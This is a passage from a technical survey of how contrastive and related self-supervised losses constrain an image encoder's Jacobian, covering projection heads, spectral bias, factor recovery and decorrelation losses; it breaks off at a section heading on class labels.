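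In one experiment, a few pseudorandom pixels that identify each image were added to photographs. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer, architectures with fewer built-in assumptions about images than a convolutional network, reached a much lower contrastive loss than a ResNet-18 but classified at close to chance level. They had evidently become sensitive to the added pixels. The ResNet was insensitive to those pixels and classified as well as it did without them.

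### What the projection head adds

A projection head leaves the encoder's Jacobian even less constrained, because the loss does not depend on changes in the embedding along directions the head discards. Ripples along these directions can even be large. If the encoder has an extra output, c sin(ωx), and the head's weights on it are zero, the loss is the same for every c and ω, but that output's slope can be as large as cω.

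The head can also compensate for changes to outputs that it does use. If the embeddings are multiplied by any invertible matrix A, and the head's first layer first multiplies its input by A⁻¹, the head's output stays the same but the encoder's Jacobian changes from J to AJ. For the Jacobian with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), multiplying the first output by 10 raises the spectral norm from 3 to 22.4 and lowers JER from 1.6 to 1.12. The loss therefore doesn't determine even summaries that are independent of scale, such as JER.

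Trained heads appear to absorb some of the insensitivity that the loss requires. Cosentino, Sengupta and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a Geometrical Understanding of Self-supervised Contrastive Learning*, show that a linear head can make two views agree by mapping the difference between their embeddings to zero, even if the encoder embeds them differently. They trained a ResNet-18 with 512 outputs and a linear head with 128. The encoder's embeddings of the views spanned nearly all 512 dimensions throughout training, while the head's rank fell, and fell further with stronger augmentations.

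*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) extends the argument to nonlinear heads. If a smooth head is exactly invariant to small augmentations, the directions in which they move the embedding have length zero under the head's pullback metric. To test how close a real head comes to this invariance, Chaudhry rotated images and measured the spread of the rotated copies' embeddings. The mean squared spread was 0.0225 in a ResNet-18 encoder and 0.0010 after the head, about 22 times smaller. Most of this reduction was overall shrinkage. Distances between rotated copies fell by a factor of 4.8 and distances between classes by a factor of 3.9, so the head compressed rotations only about 1.2 times as much as differences between classes, a small effect compared with the variation among the 15 images measured.

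The tests on SimCLR are clearer evidence. Besides the differences for noise and rotation, Chen and colleagues found that a network could tell an original image from an edge-filtered copy 96.6% of the time using the encoder's output, but only 56.3% using the head's output. Guessing would score 50%.

Heads also bring together content that the encoder keeps apart. Aubret, Triesch and Teulière (2026), in *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics*, estimate that roughly 15% of standard crop pairs from ImageNet photographs show different kinds of content, such as a mug in one crop and food in the other. The loss treats these as ordinary positive pairs. In most of the pretrained models they examined, some layer inside the head captured the co-occurrence of objects in photographs better than the encoder's output did. A low loss on such a pair therefore does not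 mean that the encoder responds weakly to the difference between a mug and food.

### Why trained networks are smoother than the loss requires

Networks trained with InfoNCE generally do not shuffle their inputs or resemble f₁₀₀. Many of them work very well on later tasks, for which such encoders would be useless. f₁ and f₁₀₀ have the same loss, so something other than the loss must favour f₁. The candidates are the network's architecture, its initial weights and the way gradient descent changes them.

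Calder and Lee describe how a network ties embeddings together. If gradient descent could move each embedding z_i freely, it would follow only the gradient for that embedding. In a network, all embeddings depend on the same weights, and for very small steps they move according to

dz_i/dt = −(1/n) Σ_j K_ij ∇L(z_j)

where n is the number of inputs and ∇L(z_j) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the j-th embedding. The factor K_ij measures how much a change of weights that moves embedding j also moves embedding i. For a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and random weights, and inputs of length 1 at an angle θ to each other, it is

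K_ij = cos θ (1/2 − θ/2π)

This is 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 at an angle of 60 degrees and 0 at a right angle. Gradient descent therefore changes the outputs for nearly identical inputs in nearly the same way, and it takes a long time to separate them, as a fine ripple requires.

Calder and Lee tested the effect on points in four clusters, starting from embeddings that ignored the clusters. When they trained a network, the clusters appeared in the embeddings within 15 steps and were still there when the embeddings settled after about 200. When they used the same loss but moved the embeddings directly, without a network, the points spread evenly around the circle and the clusters disappeared. Their theory does not guarantee that the clusters last forever, since a network may preserve them for a long time and still end at a minimiser that ignores them.

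The same mechanism helps explain spectral bias, the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones. In the usual demonstration, described in *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), researchers fit a network to a target function under squared error and split the remaining error into frequencies as training proceeds. The low-frequency error disappears first, and the high-frequency error may persist even after the loss has levelled off. According to *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics* (2025), theory relates the speed of learning to the square of the frequency for two-layer ReLU networks with inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. If learning time is proportional to that square, a pattern with 100 cycles takes 10,000 times as long to learn as a pattern with one. This is only a rough guide to f₁ and f₁₀₀, because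 InfoNCE does not give the network a fixed function to fit.

Spectral bias depends on choices that are not part of the loss. ReLU weakens it, according to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I*, because each unit can put a kink in the function. *Gradient Descent as a Shrinkage Operator for Spectral Bias* (2025) relates the learning rate and the number of steps to the range of frequencies that a network learns. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) lists methods that adjust the bias by changing the initial weights. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) reports that the bias occurs not only with plain gradient descent but also with quasi-Newton training, which uses estimates of the loss's curvature.

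Initialisation can matter even more in directions that the data never cover. If every training input has the form (x, y, 0), the gradient for the first-layer weights on the third number is always zero. Without weight decay, these weights keep their random initial values, so the encoder's slope in that direction depends on those values and on what the later layers learned from x and y.

The effect of architecture is easiest to see when positive pairs leave some factor unchanged, as the shifts of x did with y. In *The Loss Is Not Enough*, Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues (2026) prove that in one such setting a map that distorts the distances between the true factors has a lower loss than any map that preserves those distances. In their experiments, the true factors were points on a sphere, and the two members of a positive pair always shared the first coordinate. They used R², which is 1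 for perfect prediction, to measure how well a linear function of the embeddings predicted the true factors. A general-purpose network scored 0.06 when the inputs were the factors themselves and 0.05 when the inputs were a linear transformation of them. Networks designed to invert the process that generated the inputs scored 0.99 in both cases, with the same loss and pairs.

Natural images gave a weaker version of the same result. Zaliaduonis and colleagues used SimCLR to train three networks of about 11 million parameters each. A ResNet-18 was the most accurate, followed by a vision transformer and then a network that treats an image as an unstructured list of numbers. Removing cropping from the augmentations considerably widened the gap between the first and the last. Accuracy is only indirect evidence about slopes, but these results show that the network matters more when the pairs provide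 less information.

Architecture and augmentations together still do not rule out encoders with low contrastive loss and poor accuracy. Saunshi and colleagues deliberately trained one using SimCLR's full set of augmentations and a slightly modified ResNet. Ordinary training makes such encoders unlikely, but it does not limit how steeply an encoder's output can change with its input. Networks can still learn high frequencies given enough time, and trained networks remain steep enough in some directions to have adversarial examples, where tiny, deliberately chosen input changes cause errors.

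## What the losses do fix, and under which assumptions

The circle encoders f₁ and f₁₀₀ have the same contrastive loss only because views never differ in y. Suppose the augmentation also shifts y, so that the y values of two views differ by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation 0.001. The average similarity of positive partners is then 0.99998 for f₁ and 0.82 for f₁₀₀. Both encoders' embeddings remain uniform, so with many negatives and a temperature of 0.5, the loss of f₁₀₀ is about 0.36 higher than that of f₁. A loss on embeddings can therefore constrain slopes, to a degree that depends on how the views differ and on how the data and the embeddings are distributed.

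### Alignment as a penalty on slopes

Suppose the two views of an image x are x + d and x + d′, where d and d′ are small, independent random changes with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. To first order, the embeddings of the views differ by J(d − d′). Since d − d′ has covariance 2Σ, the expected squared distance between the embeddings is

E‖f(x + d) − f(x + d′)‖² ≈ 2 tr(JΣJᵀ)

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the changes have variance s² in every input direction, the right-hand side is 2s²‖J‖_F², a penalty on the squared Frobenius norm. For embeddings of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity. The alignment term in Wang and Isola's limit is therefore a constant plus the average of tr(JΣJᵀ)/τ, where J includes the projection head and the normalisation.

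The penalty limits sensitivity only along the augmentation directions. Suppose the Jacobian has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), and each view independently perturbs only the first input, with standard deviation 0.01. The expected squared distance between the two outputs is then 2 × 0.0001 × (2² + 1²) = 0.001. The Jacobian's second column does not enter the calculation, so multiplying it by 1,000 would not change the penalty. The augmentation directions also differ between images. For example, brightening an image adds a multiple of the image to itself.

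Christopher Bishop found a similar equivalence for supervised networks in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (1995). Tikhonov regularisation here means penalising large derivatives to stabilise the fit. When a network is trained with squared error, adding noise of variance s² to its inputs adds approximately s²‖J‖_F² to the expected error, plus a term containing second derivatives. That term averages to zero once the network predicts the mean of its targets. In alignment, the target is the other view's embedding, so for symmetric noise the second derivatives appear only in much smaller terms, of order s⁴.

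Ordinary crops and colour distortions are far too large for this approximation. If each view shifts x by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation s, the ripple 0.001 sin(10,000x) from the previous section adds exactly 10⁻⁶(1 − exp(−(10,000s)²)) to the mean squared distance between views. The approximation gives 10⁻⁶(10,000s)². The two values agree to within 1% at s = 0.00001, but at s = 0.01 the approximation is 10,000 times too large.

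### Spread and the Poincaré inequality

Alignment only pushes slopes down, and a constant encoder satisfies it perfectly. The terms that prevent collapse push the other way, because embeddings cannot vary across a connected dataset unless the encoder has a slope somewhere. The Poincaré inequality says how much slope is necessary. If the coordinates of x are independent standard normal variables, then for any smooth function g,

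Var g(x) ≤ E‖∇g(x)‖²

where ∇g is the gradient of g. One proof uses Hermite polynomials, which do for Gaussian variables what sines and cosines do for periodic functions. They split g into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part and so on, all uncorrelated with one another. Let w_k be the variance of the part of degree k. The total variance is w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …, while the mean squared gradient is w₁ + 2w₂ + 3w₃ + …, because differentiation multiplies the mean square of the degree-k part by k. The second sum is at least as large as the first, and they are equal only if g is linear.

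Applying the inequality to each output coordinate and adding the results gives

E‖J(x)‖_F² ≥ total variance of the embedding

VICReg's variance term is meant to keep the standard deviation of each embedding coordinate at 1 or above. If it does so for 2,048 coordinates, the average squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian must be at least 2,048. For embeddings of length 1, the total variance is 1 minus the squared length of the average embedding. If those embeddings are spread uniformly over the unit sphere, their average is zero, so the Jacobian's average squared Frobenius norm must be at least 1.

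This minimum is weak for an individual direction. With 150,528 standard normal inputs, an average squared norm of 1 means that a random step of length 1 moves the embedding by about 0.0026. The inequality also sets no upper limit, and it sets no limit at any particular input. For example, if g rises linearly from −1 to 1 as x goes from −0.01 to 0.01 and is constant outside that interval, its variance is 0.995 and its mean squared slope is about 80, but its slope is zero at 99.2% of inputs.

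For other distributions the inequality becomes Var g ≤ C·E‖∇g‖², where the constant C depends on the data. C is large if the data form clusters joined only by sparsely populated regions. If the clusters are completely separate, no finite C exists, because an encoder can give each cluster its own constant embedding, so that its embeddings vary but its slope is zero at every data point. Photographs of different kinds of object may well form such clusters, so the guaranteed minimum for natural images could be close to zero.

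### The spectral view

Together, alignment and spread favour functions that vary across the dataset but change little between positive partners. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, describe these functions with an operator T. Applied to a function φ, it gives the value that φ is expected to have at the positive partner of z:

(Tφ)(z) = E[φ(z′) | z]

If T only multiplies φ by a number λ, then φ is an eigenfunction, and λ is the correlation between its values at the two partners. If an encoder's output coordinates must be uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, the alignment loss is smallest when they span the non-constant eigenfunctions with the largest λ. When positive partners differ by small random steps, the difference between T and the identity behaves like a Laplacian, an operator that measures how quickly a function varies over the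 data. The coordinates that minimize the loss are then the most slowly varying functions. Slow feature analysis, an older method that extracts the slowest-changing features of a signal, uses the same mathematics. InfoNCE has a uniformity term instead of the strict conditions on variance and correlation, so these results apply to it only approximately.

The eigenvalues can be calculated explicitly for Gaussian data. Let z be standard normal and let its partner be z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η, where η is independent standard normal noise and ρ is between 0 and 1. The eigenfunctions are the Hermite polynomials, and the eigenvalue for degree k is ρᵏ, so a unit of variance in the degree-k part adds 2(1 − ρᵏ) to the alignment loss. For ρ = 0.99, the factor 1 − ρᵏ is 0.01 for linear functions, 0.02 for quadratic ones and 0.63 for degree 100, but it never exceeds 1. At low degrees the factor grows nearly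 in proportion to k, as the mean squared gradient does, so the loss acts as a Jacobian penalty. At high degrees it levels off, which is why fine ripples add so little to the loss relative to their mean squared gradient.

### Volume and data density

Some losses constrain the whole distribution of the embeddings, and this ties the Jacobian to the density of the data. Suppose an encoder is smooth and one-to-one between spaces of equal dimension. A small region of volume V around x contains probability p(x)V, where p is the data density, and the encoder maps it to a region of volume |det J(x)|V. The density of the embeddings is therefore

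q(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|

If the embeddings are uniform, q is constant and |det J(x)| is proportional to p(x). In one dimension, this determines the slope up to its sign. For example, suppose inputs between 0 and 1 have density 1.8 in the lower half and 0.2 in the upper half. Apart from the transition between the halves, a smooth one-to-one encoder that spreads these inputs evenly over the same interval must have slope 1.8 in the lower half and 0.2 in the upper half, or -1.8 and -0.2 if it reverses their order.

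Balestriero and colleagues base JEPA-SCORE, their name for the log-volume, on this relation. They extend it to Gaussian embeddings because almost all of a high-dimensional Gaussian's mass lies near a sphere and is spread nearly uniformly over it. But image encoders are not one-to-one, so the density at an embedding is a sum over all inputs that share it. Each input x contributes p(x) divided by the product of the non-zero singular values at x. The loss fixes only this sum, so an encoder can stretch too much at one of these inputs and too little at another. Balestriero and colleagues' theorem handles augmentations by averaging over all views of an image, but in practice they compute the score from a single view.

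In two dimensions, they used the learned score to move random points step by step towards dense regions, with added noise, and recovered the distribution of the training data. For photographs, the true density is unknown, so the evidence is indirect. They scored ImageNet images with DINOv2, MetaCLIP and two versions of I-JEPA, and found that the same images had the highest and lowest scores within a class in all four models. Flying birds had high scores and seated birds had low ones. Handwritten digits and pictures of galaxies generally scored below ImageNet photographs, most clearly in the models with more training data. These results fit the theory, but a simpler property, such as the plain sky behind a flying bird, might also explain some of the rankings.

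The argument also assumes that the embeddings are uniform or Gaussian. *InfoNCE Induces Gaussian Distribution* (Betser, Gofer and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which InfoNCE produces such embeddings. If the average embedding is zero, the average similarity of positive partners is at most η₂, which measures how well a view's features can be predicted from the original image. For example, if a view is A times the original plus independent noise, scaled so that the variance stays at 1, then η₂ = A², and A = 0.9 limits the average similarity to 0.81. The paper also assumes that training raises the similarity to a plateau, after which only the uniformity term can improve. The best distribution is then uniform on the sphere, and its projections onto a fixed number of dimensions approach a Gaussian as the number of output dimensions grows. For embeddings not scaled to length 1, it further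 assumes that the lengths concentrate around one value. A second proof replaces the plateau assumption with a small additional penalty.

For SimCLR's augmentations the bound is probably uninformative, since a network can nearly always identify the image a view came from, which puts η₂ close to 1. A larger problem is that if natural images vary in 100 ways, a smooth encoder maps them to a set of at most 100 dimensions, which cannot fill a sphere in 2,048-dimensional space. Individual projections of that set can still look Gaussian, just as a million random points on the sphere have nearly normal projections but occupy none of its area. Approximately Gaussian projections therefore do not show that the density formula's premise holds.

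Even exact uniformity fixes only the product of the singular values. Consider the shear (x, y) → (x + 10y, y) on the square with wrapped edges. It slides each horizontal line sideways by ten times its height. Because it maps the square onto itself one-to-one and preserves areas, uniform inputs give uniform outputs. Its Jacobian has rows (1, 10) and (0, 1), determinant 1, and singular values of about 10.1 and 0.099. The identity map also has determinant 1, but both its singular values are 1. JEPA-SCORE is 0 for both maps, and would still be 0 if the shear used 1,000 instead of 10.

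Alignment differs between the two maps only if views vary in y. When the changes to x and y are independent with variance s², the expected squared distance between views is 204s² for the shear and 4s² for the unchanged square. When views vary only in x, the distance is 2s² for both.

Klindt and colleagues proved a theorem about this combination. They consider smooth, invertible maps of n-dimensional space that preserve the standard Gaussian distribution, with positive partners that differ by very small steps of equal variance in every direction. As the steps shrink, the alignment loss divided by their variance approaches the average of ‖J‖_F². Because the maps preserve the distribution, log |det J| averages zero, and because the arithmetic mean of the squared singular values is never below their geometric mean, the average of ‖J‖_F² is then at least n. It equals n only if every singular value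 is 1 everywhere, in which case the map is a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and cannot be a shear.

### Recovering the factors behind the data

Such theorems apply to images if a few factors, such as an object's position and the lighting, determine each image. The image is then x = g(z), where z contains the factors and g is an unknown one-to-one function that turns them into pixels. An encoder f recovers the factors if f(g(z)) is a simple function of z, such as a rotation.

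*Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) proves a result of this kind for InfoNCE. It assumes that z is uniform on a sphere and that the probability density of a partner z′ is proportional to exp(κ z·z′), so partners cluster around z equally in all directions. With infinitely many negatives, the loss is, apart from constants, the cross-entropy between this true distribution of partners and the encoder's model of it, which is proportional to exp(f(x)·f(x′)/τ). Cross-entropy is smallest when the two distributions match. To match them, the encoder must preserve all dot products up to a constant factor, and a differentiable map with this property is a rotation or reflection times a scale. If embeddings have length 1, an exact match requires τ = 1/κ.

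This determines the encoder's Jacobian along the data manifold. If f(g(z)) = Az for an orthogonal matrix A, which only rotates or reflects, the chain rule gives

J_f J_g = A

for steps along the sphere of factors. Every small step in the factors then moves the embedding by exactly its own length. In pixels, the singular values of the encoder along the manifold are the reciprocals of those of g. Suppose that changing one factor by 0.01 changes the pixels by 5, measured as the length of the change, while changing another factor by 0.01 changes them by 0.001. The encoder shrinks the first pixel change 500 times and magnifies the second tenfold. Recovery thus fixes the sensitivity but does not make it small or even.

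Zimmermann and colleagues tested the theorem with ten factors and a random network as g. The R² of recovery was 99.4% when all assumptions held, and between 98.1% and 99.9% when they changed the distribution of the factors, the distribution of the partners, or both. A linear function of the raw observations reached only 62% to 68%. Recovery failed when the distribution of the factors was narrower than the distribution of partners around an anchor, because positives then looked like negatives.

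Klindt and colleagues proved a similar result for LeJEPA, the method of Balestriero and LeCun that pushes embeddings towards a Gaussian. The result assumes that factors and partners follow the Gaussian model with correlation ρ described above, and that the embeddings are exactly standard normal, with as many dimensions as there are factors. Each output coordinate then has a correlation of w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … between partners, where the variances w_k add up to 1. This correlation is at most ρ and reaches ρ only for linear functions, so the best encoder is a rotation or reflection of the factors. The proof doesn't require small steps or a differentiable encoder. Conversely, among models with independent factors, the same distribution for both partners and additive noise, only Gaussian factors guarantee linear recovery. For other distributions, the slowest function of a factor is still monotonic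 but curved, so the encoder's slope varies with the input.

In simulations with up to 1,024 Gaussian factors, LeJEPA's regulariser and VICReg both reached an R² above 0.999. InfoNCE, with a fixed setting for how quickly similarity falls with distance, reached 0.72 with 1,024 factors. Klindt and colleagues then trained encoders on images of a simulated two-joint robot arm. R² was 0.95 when they sampled the joint angles from the Gaussian model with high ρ. R² never exceeded 0.50 when they used pairs of frames from the arm moving under a trained controller.

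#### Pairs that vary some factors too little

Positive pairs in practice rarely vary all factors equally. Rusak, Reizinger and colleagues (2024), in *InfoNCE*, object that recovery theories assume either equal variation in all factors or none at all in some, which does not describe augmentations such as strong cropping. Klindt and colleagues show that unequal variation can make an encoder ignore a factor that varies more. Suppose a slow factor has correlation 0.99 between partners and a fast factor has 0.9. The square of the slow factor, suitably scaled, has correlation 0.98, which is still higher than the fast factor's. An encoder with two uncorrelated outputs therefore does best by encoding the slow factor twice, once directly and once squared, and its slope with respect to the fast factor is zero. Their experiments showed this substitution. Rusak and colleagues propose AnInfoNCE, a version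 of the loss that allows unequal variation. It recovered more of the lost information on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but lowered accuracy on later tasks.

The diversity condition of Zaliaduonis and colleagues requires that a positive partner can fall in any region of factor space that has non-zero probability, whatever the anchor. The model of Zimmermann and colleagues satisfies this condition because exp(κ z·z′) is positive everywhere. The condition fails if every pair shares some factors u and varies only the others, v. Zaliaduonis and colleagues proved that multiplying v by a number slightly below 1 and rescaling the whole vector to length 1 then gives a lower loss than any rotation. This map brings partners closer together and, if the change is small enough, reduces uniformity only negligibly. The loss therefore favours lower sensitivity to the factors that vary.

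Their general-purpose network did badly in the previous section's experiments because pairs shared one factor. The same kind of network reached an R² of at least 0.99 for all five versions of g when the condition held. R² fell for every version when it did not hold, though only to 0.72 for one of them. They also tried a corrected loss whose negatives share the anchor's fixed factors. Rotations minimise this loss, but other maps can too, and R² rose only to between 0.60 and 0.65 for four of the five versions.

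#### Near-optimal encoders

Real training stops short of the exact minimum, and for near-optimal encoders the theorems bound embeddings but not slopes. For the Gaussian model, Klindt and colleagues show that some rotation or reflection Q satisfies

E‖f(g(z)) − Qz‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)², where D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ))

Here δ is how much the alignment loss exceeds its minimum, and ε is the error in the embeddings' covariance. With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0, D is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11. A ripple too small to noticeably affect this average can still have any slope, so an R² of 0.999 does not show that the Jacobian is close to the one in the theorem.

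The theorems also describe the encoder only on images that g can produce. If ten factors generated all natural images, the theorems would not constrain the encoder's slopes in the remaining 150,518 directions at each image.

### Local isometry up to scale

*Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) argues that contrastive encoders are locally isometric up to scale, meaning that near any given input they multiply all short distances along the data manifold by the same number. The paper reaches this conclusion about the Jacobian without modelling how factors generate images.

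Their argument replaces InfoNCE with a simpler loss, the mean squared distance between an input and its positive partner minus λ times the entropy of the embeddings. Entropy measures how widely the embeddings spread, and λ sets its weight. Let G = JᵀJ be the pullback metric, restricted to directions along the manifold. If partners differ by small steps with variance c in every such direction, the alignment part is approximately c tr(G). The density formula turns the entropy part into −(λ/2) log det G plus a term that does not depend on the encoder. At each input, the loss is therefore

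c tr(G) − (λ/2) log det G

Each eigenvalue γ of G contributes cγ − (λ/2) log γ, which is smallest at γ = λ/(2c). All eigenvalues take this value at the optimum, so every singular value along the manifold is √(λ/(2c)). For example, with λ = 1 and c = 0.005, the encoder stretches every short step along the manifold tenfold.

The proof assumes that the encoder is smooth and one-to-one on the manifold, that it has a non-zero slope in every direction along it, and that it reaches the optimum separately at each input. The most important assumption is that the steps have equal variance in all directions. If they have covariance Σ instead, the same calculation gives G = (λ/2)Σ⁻¹, so the encoder is most sensitive where views vary least. A direction with 1/10,000 of the variance gets a slope 100 times as steep. If views do not vary in some direction, the simplified loss has no minimum, because it keeps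 falling as the slope in that direction grows.

The result also conflicts with the idea behind JEPA-SCORE. If c is the same everywhere, the encoder magnifies volumes equally at every input, so its log-volume carries no information about the data density. The conflict arises because the simplified loss lets the embeddings occupy any volume, whereas uniformity on a sphere spreads them over a fixed area. Both results can hold if the data are uniform along the manifold, as Zimmermann and colleagues assume for the factors. Chen and colleagues allow c, and therefore the scale, to vary between inputs, but the scale would match the density only if augmentations were larger where data are sparse, in one particular proportion.

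Their evidence comes from text encoders. For pairs of documents that lie close together in one model's embedding space, the distances correlated strongly with those in another model, above 0.8 on one dataset, but for distant pairs the correlation fell to nearly zero. The nearest neighbours in two contrastive models had an overlap of 0.7 to 0.8 for the single nearest document and about 0.4 for the nearest 50. For GloVe and fastText, two older word-embedding models without a contrastive loss, the overlap was between 0.1 and 0.17. These results show that contrastive encoders agree about short distances, but the encoders could still all be more sensitive in some directions than in others. GloVe and fastText also differ from the newer models in much more than the loss.

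Balestriero and colleagues report singular values for image encoders, measured over all pixel directions rather than only those along the manifold. For one I-JEPA model, the largest was 6.0 at one image and 117.6 at another. At the second image, the next four were 52.1, 39.8, 25.2 and 17.9. The large change between images is compatible with a scale that varies from input to input. An isometry would not give such unequal values at a single image, unless the strongest directions lie mostly off the manifold.

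### Constraints by input direction

| Input directions | What the loss constrains | Responsible term | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation directions | Pushes the average squared slope down | Alignment | Views differ by small steps |
| Directions in which the data vary, taken together | Sets a minimum for the average squared slope | Spread | The data satisfy a Poincaré inequality; separate clusters do not |
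| Directions along the data manifold, taken together | Ties the product of the singular values to the data density | Uniform or Gaussian embeddings | The embeddings match the target distribution exactly, and the encoder is one-to-one on the manifold |
| Each direction along the manifold | Fixes the slope with respect to the true factors, up to rotation and scale | Alignment and spread together | The encoder is an exact minimiser, the factors have the assumed distribution, and pairs vary all of them equally |
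| Each direction along the manifold | Makes all slopes at an input equal | Alignment and entropy in a simplified loss | Views differ by small steps of equal variance, and the encoder is optimal at each input |
| Directions off the manifold that views never explore | Nothing | None | None |

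## How different objectives compare, in theory and in 26 vision encoders

Losses that use class labels, captions, a teacher network or hidden pixels limit the Jacobian differently from contrastive losses. Chung and Kim (ICML 2026) proposed a single account of these limits for all the common objectives and tested it on 26 pretrained vision encoders. Their February preprint covered 21 encoders, and the abstract on the conference website still gives that number.

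### The part of the Jacobian that a loss depends on

The account starts from the chain rule. If a loss L depends on the embedding z = f(x), its gradient with respect to the input is

∂L/∂x = g J(x), where g = ∂L/∂z

The row vector g has one entry per output, so the product combines all the rows of the Jacobian into one. If the embedding moves at right angles to g, the loss does not change to first order. Chung and Kim conclude that a loss constrains only the part of the Jacobian that appears in this product and leaves the rest weakly constrained.

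For CLIP, g is a weighted sum of caption embeddings, so the loss only weakly constrains sensitivity outside the subspace the captions span. In DINO, a matrix W turns the embedding into scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities p. If q is the teacher's output, then g = (p − q)ᵀW, which lies in the subspace spanned by the rows of W. For MAE, g is the reconstruction error passed back through the decoder. For contrastive and clustering losses, g points along the directions that separate images or cluster centres.

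Chung and Kim make an exception for decorrelation losses. Let Σ again be the covariance of the input changes made by augmentation. The embedding's response to augmentation has covariance JΣJᵀ, and they state that Barlow Twins and VICReg act on this matrix directly. If augmentation changed every pixel independently by the same amount, removing the correlations would make the rows of J perpendicular. Sensitivity would tend to spread over many directions, so on this account, JER should be higher for these two methods than for the others.

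### Gradients with respect to inputs and weights

The product gJ describes how the loss would change if the image changed. Training instead changes the weights θ, following the gradient g ∂z/∂θ, which does not contain J. As a result, gJ can be zero even when training has determined J. For example, a linear model f(x) = wx can be trained with squared error to output 2 at x = 1. Training sets w = 2, which fixes the model's slope everywhere. The error at x = 1 is then zero, so g and gJ are also zero, and by Chung and Kim's criterion the loss constrains nothing. The same happens in the recovery theorems, where an exact minimum can determine every singular value along the data manifold.

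A non-zero gJ doesn't guarantee that the loss controls J either. Adding a ripple that is zero at every training input changes the encoder's J, and usually gJ, without changing the loss.

The argument about subspaces also depends on their size. The smaller CLIP encoders have 512 outputs, and each training batch contained 32,768 captions. Unless all the caption embeddings lie in a subspace of fewer than 512 dimensions, they span the whole output space, and no direction is perpendicular to all of them. At a single image, g is only one direction, but it differs between images, and the same weights determine the Jacobian at every image.

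So the account describes only which changes to an embedding affect a loss at a given moment, but training determines more than that. Averaging each loss over views and images gives a firmer answer.

### Barlow Twins and VICReg

Barlow Twins pushes C, the matrix of correlations between the outputs for one view and those for the other, towards the identity. To first order, two views of an image have embeddings z + Jδ and z + Jδ′, where δ and δ′ are the input changes. Chung and Kim derive C ≈ JΣJᵀ from this. But with the mean of z subtracted, the average product of the two embeddings is

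E[(z + Jδ)(z + Jδ′)ᵀ] = K + E[Jδδ′ᵀJᵀ] = K

where K is the covariance of z over the dataset. The term with the Jacobian averages to zero because the method draws the two alterations independently. It would survive if both views had the same alteration, and even then it would be added to K.

The augmentations enter through the normalisation instead. Zbontar and colleagues divide each entry by the standard deviations of the two outputs within their views. Output i has variance V_i over the data and variance s_i from augmentation, where s_i is the average i-th diagonal entry of JΣJᵀ. The correlations are therefore

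C_ij = K_ij / √((V_i + s_i)(V_j + s_j)), and on the diagonal C_ii = V_i / (V_i + s_i)

With V = 1 and s = 0.25, the diagonal entry is 0.8 and its penalty (1 − 0.8)² is 0.04. Halving the response to augmentation reduces s to 0.0625, which raises the entry to 0.94 and cuts the penalty to 0.0035. Barlow Twins thus penalises slopes along the augmentation directions, relative to each output's spread over the data, which is similar to the alignment penalty in a contrastive loss. The prediction of a high JER depends on the off-diagonal entries of JΣJᵀ, which do not appear in the Barlow Twins loss.

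An experiment by Zbontar and colleagues fits this calculation. They removed the division by the standard deviations, so that C_ii became V_i on average. The penalty on s then disappears, apart from an effect of chance correlations in finite batches. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.2% to 53.4%. Removing the division also lets the scale of the outputs drift, so the lost penalty may not be the only cause of the drop.

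VICReg does contain the off-diagonal entries. Bardes and colleagues compute the covariance within each view, which is K + E[JΣJᵀ], and penalise its off-diagonal part. Suppose an input has four coordinates (a, b, c, d). The first two vary over the data independently with variance 1, and augmentation adds independent noise of standard deviation 0.01 to c and d, which are otherwise zero. Compare two encoders:

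| | (a + 50c, b + 50c) | (a + 50c, b + 50d) |
|---|---|---|
| JER | 1.03 | 2 |
| Barlow Twins matrix C | 0.8 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 0.8 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere |
| VICReg covariance between outputs | 0.25 | 0 |
| VICReg loss with the published weights | 25.125 | 25 |

The Barlow Twins loss is the same for both encoders, although one has almost all its sensitivity in a single direction. The VICReg loss is lower for the encoder with the higher JER, but only by 0.125. The remaining 25 comes from the distance between views, which would be zero if the encoder ignored c and d. VICReg's covariance penalty can also be zero when two covariances cancel, because it depends only on their sum. For example, two outputs can have covariance −0.25 over the data and 0.25 in their response to augmentation.

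An encoder can minimize the Barlow Twins or VICReg loss without a Jacobian that has many sensitive directions. For example, an encoder could compute a single number y from the input and output cos 2πmy and sin 2πmy for m = 1, …, 4,096. If y is uniform and identical across views of the same input, these 8,192 outputs are mutually uncorrelated and the Barlow Twins loss is exactly zero. Multiplying the outputs by a suitable constant also makes the VICReg loss zero. Because every output depends only on y, the encoder's JER is 1 at every input.

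Decorrelation shapes the Jacobian as Chung and Kim suggest in one special case. A linear encoder has the same Jacobian J everywhere, so K = JΣ_xJᵀ, where Σ_x is the covariance of the images. If the pixels were also uncorrelated and had equal variance, a diagonal K would make the rows of J perpendicular. LeJEPA's Gaussian target would do the same, so even in this case the effect is not unique to decorrelation losses.

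The loss and the measurement also differ because JER describes the encoder without its projection head, whereas the loss in both methods acts on the head's 8,192 outputs. The head receives 2,048 numbers from the encoder, so the Jacobian of the encoder and head together has rank at most 2,048. Its 8,192 rows therefore cannot all be non-zero and perpendicular.

### Class labels

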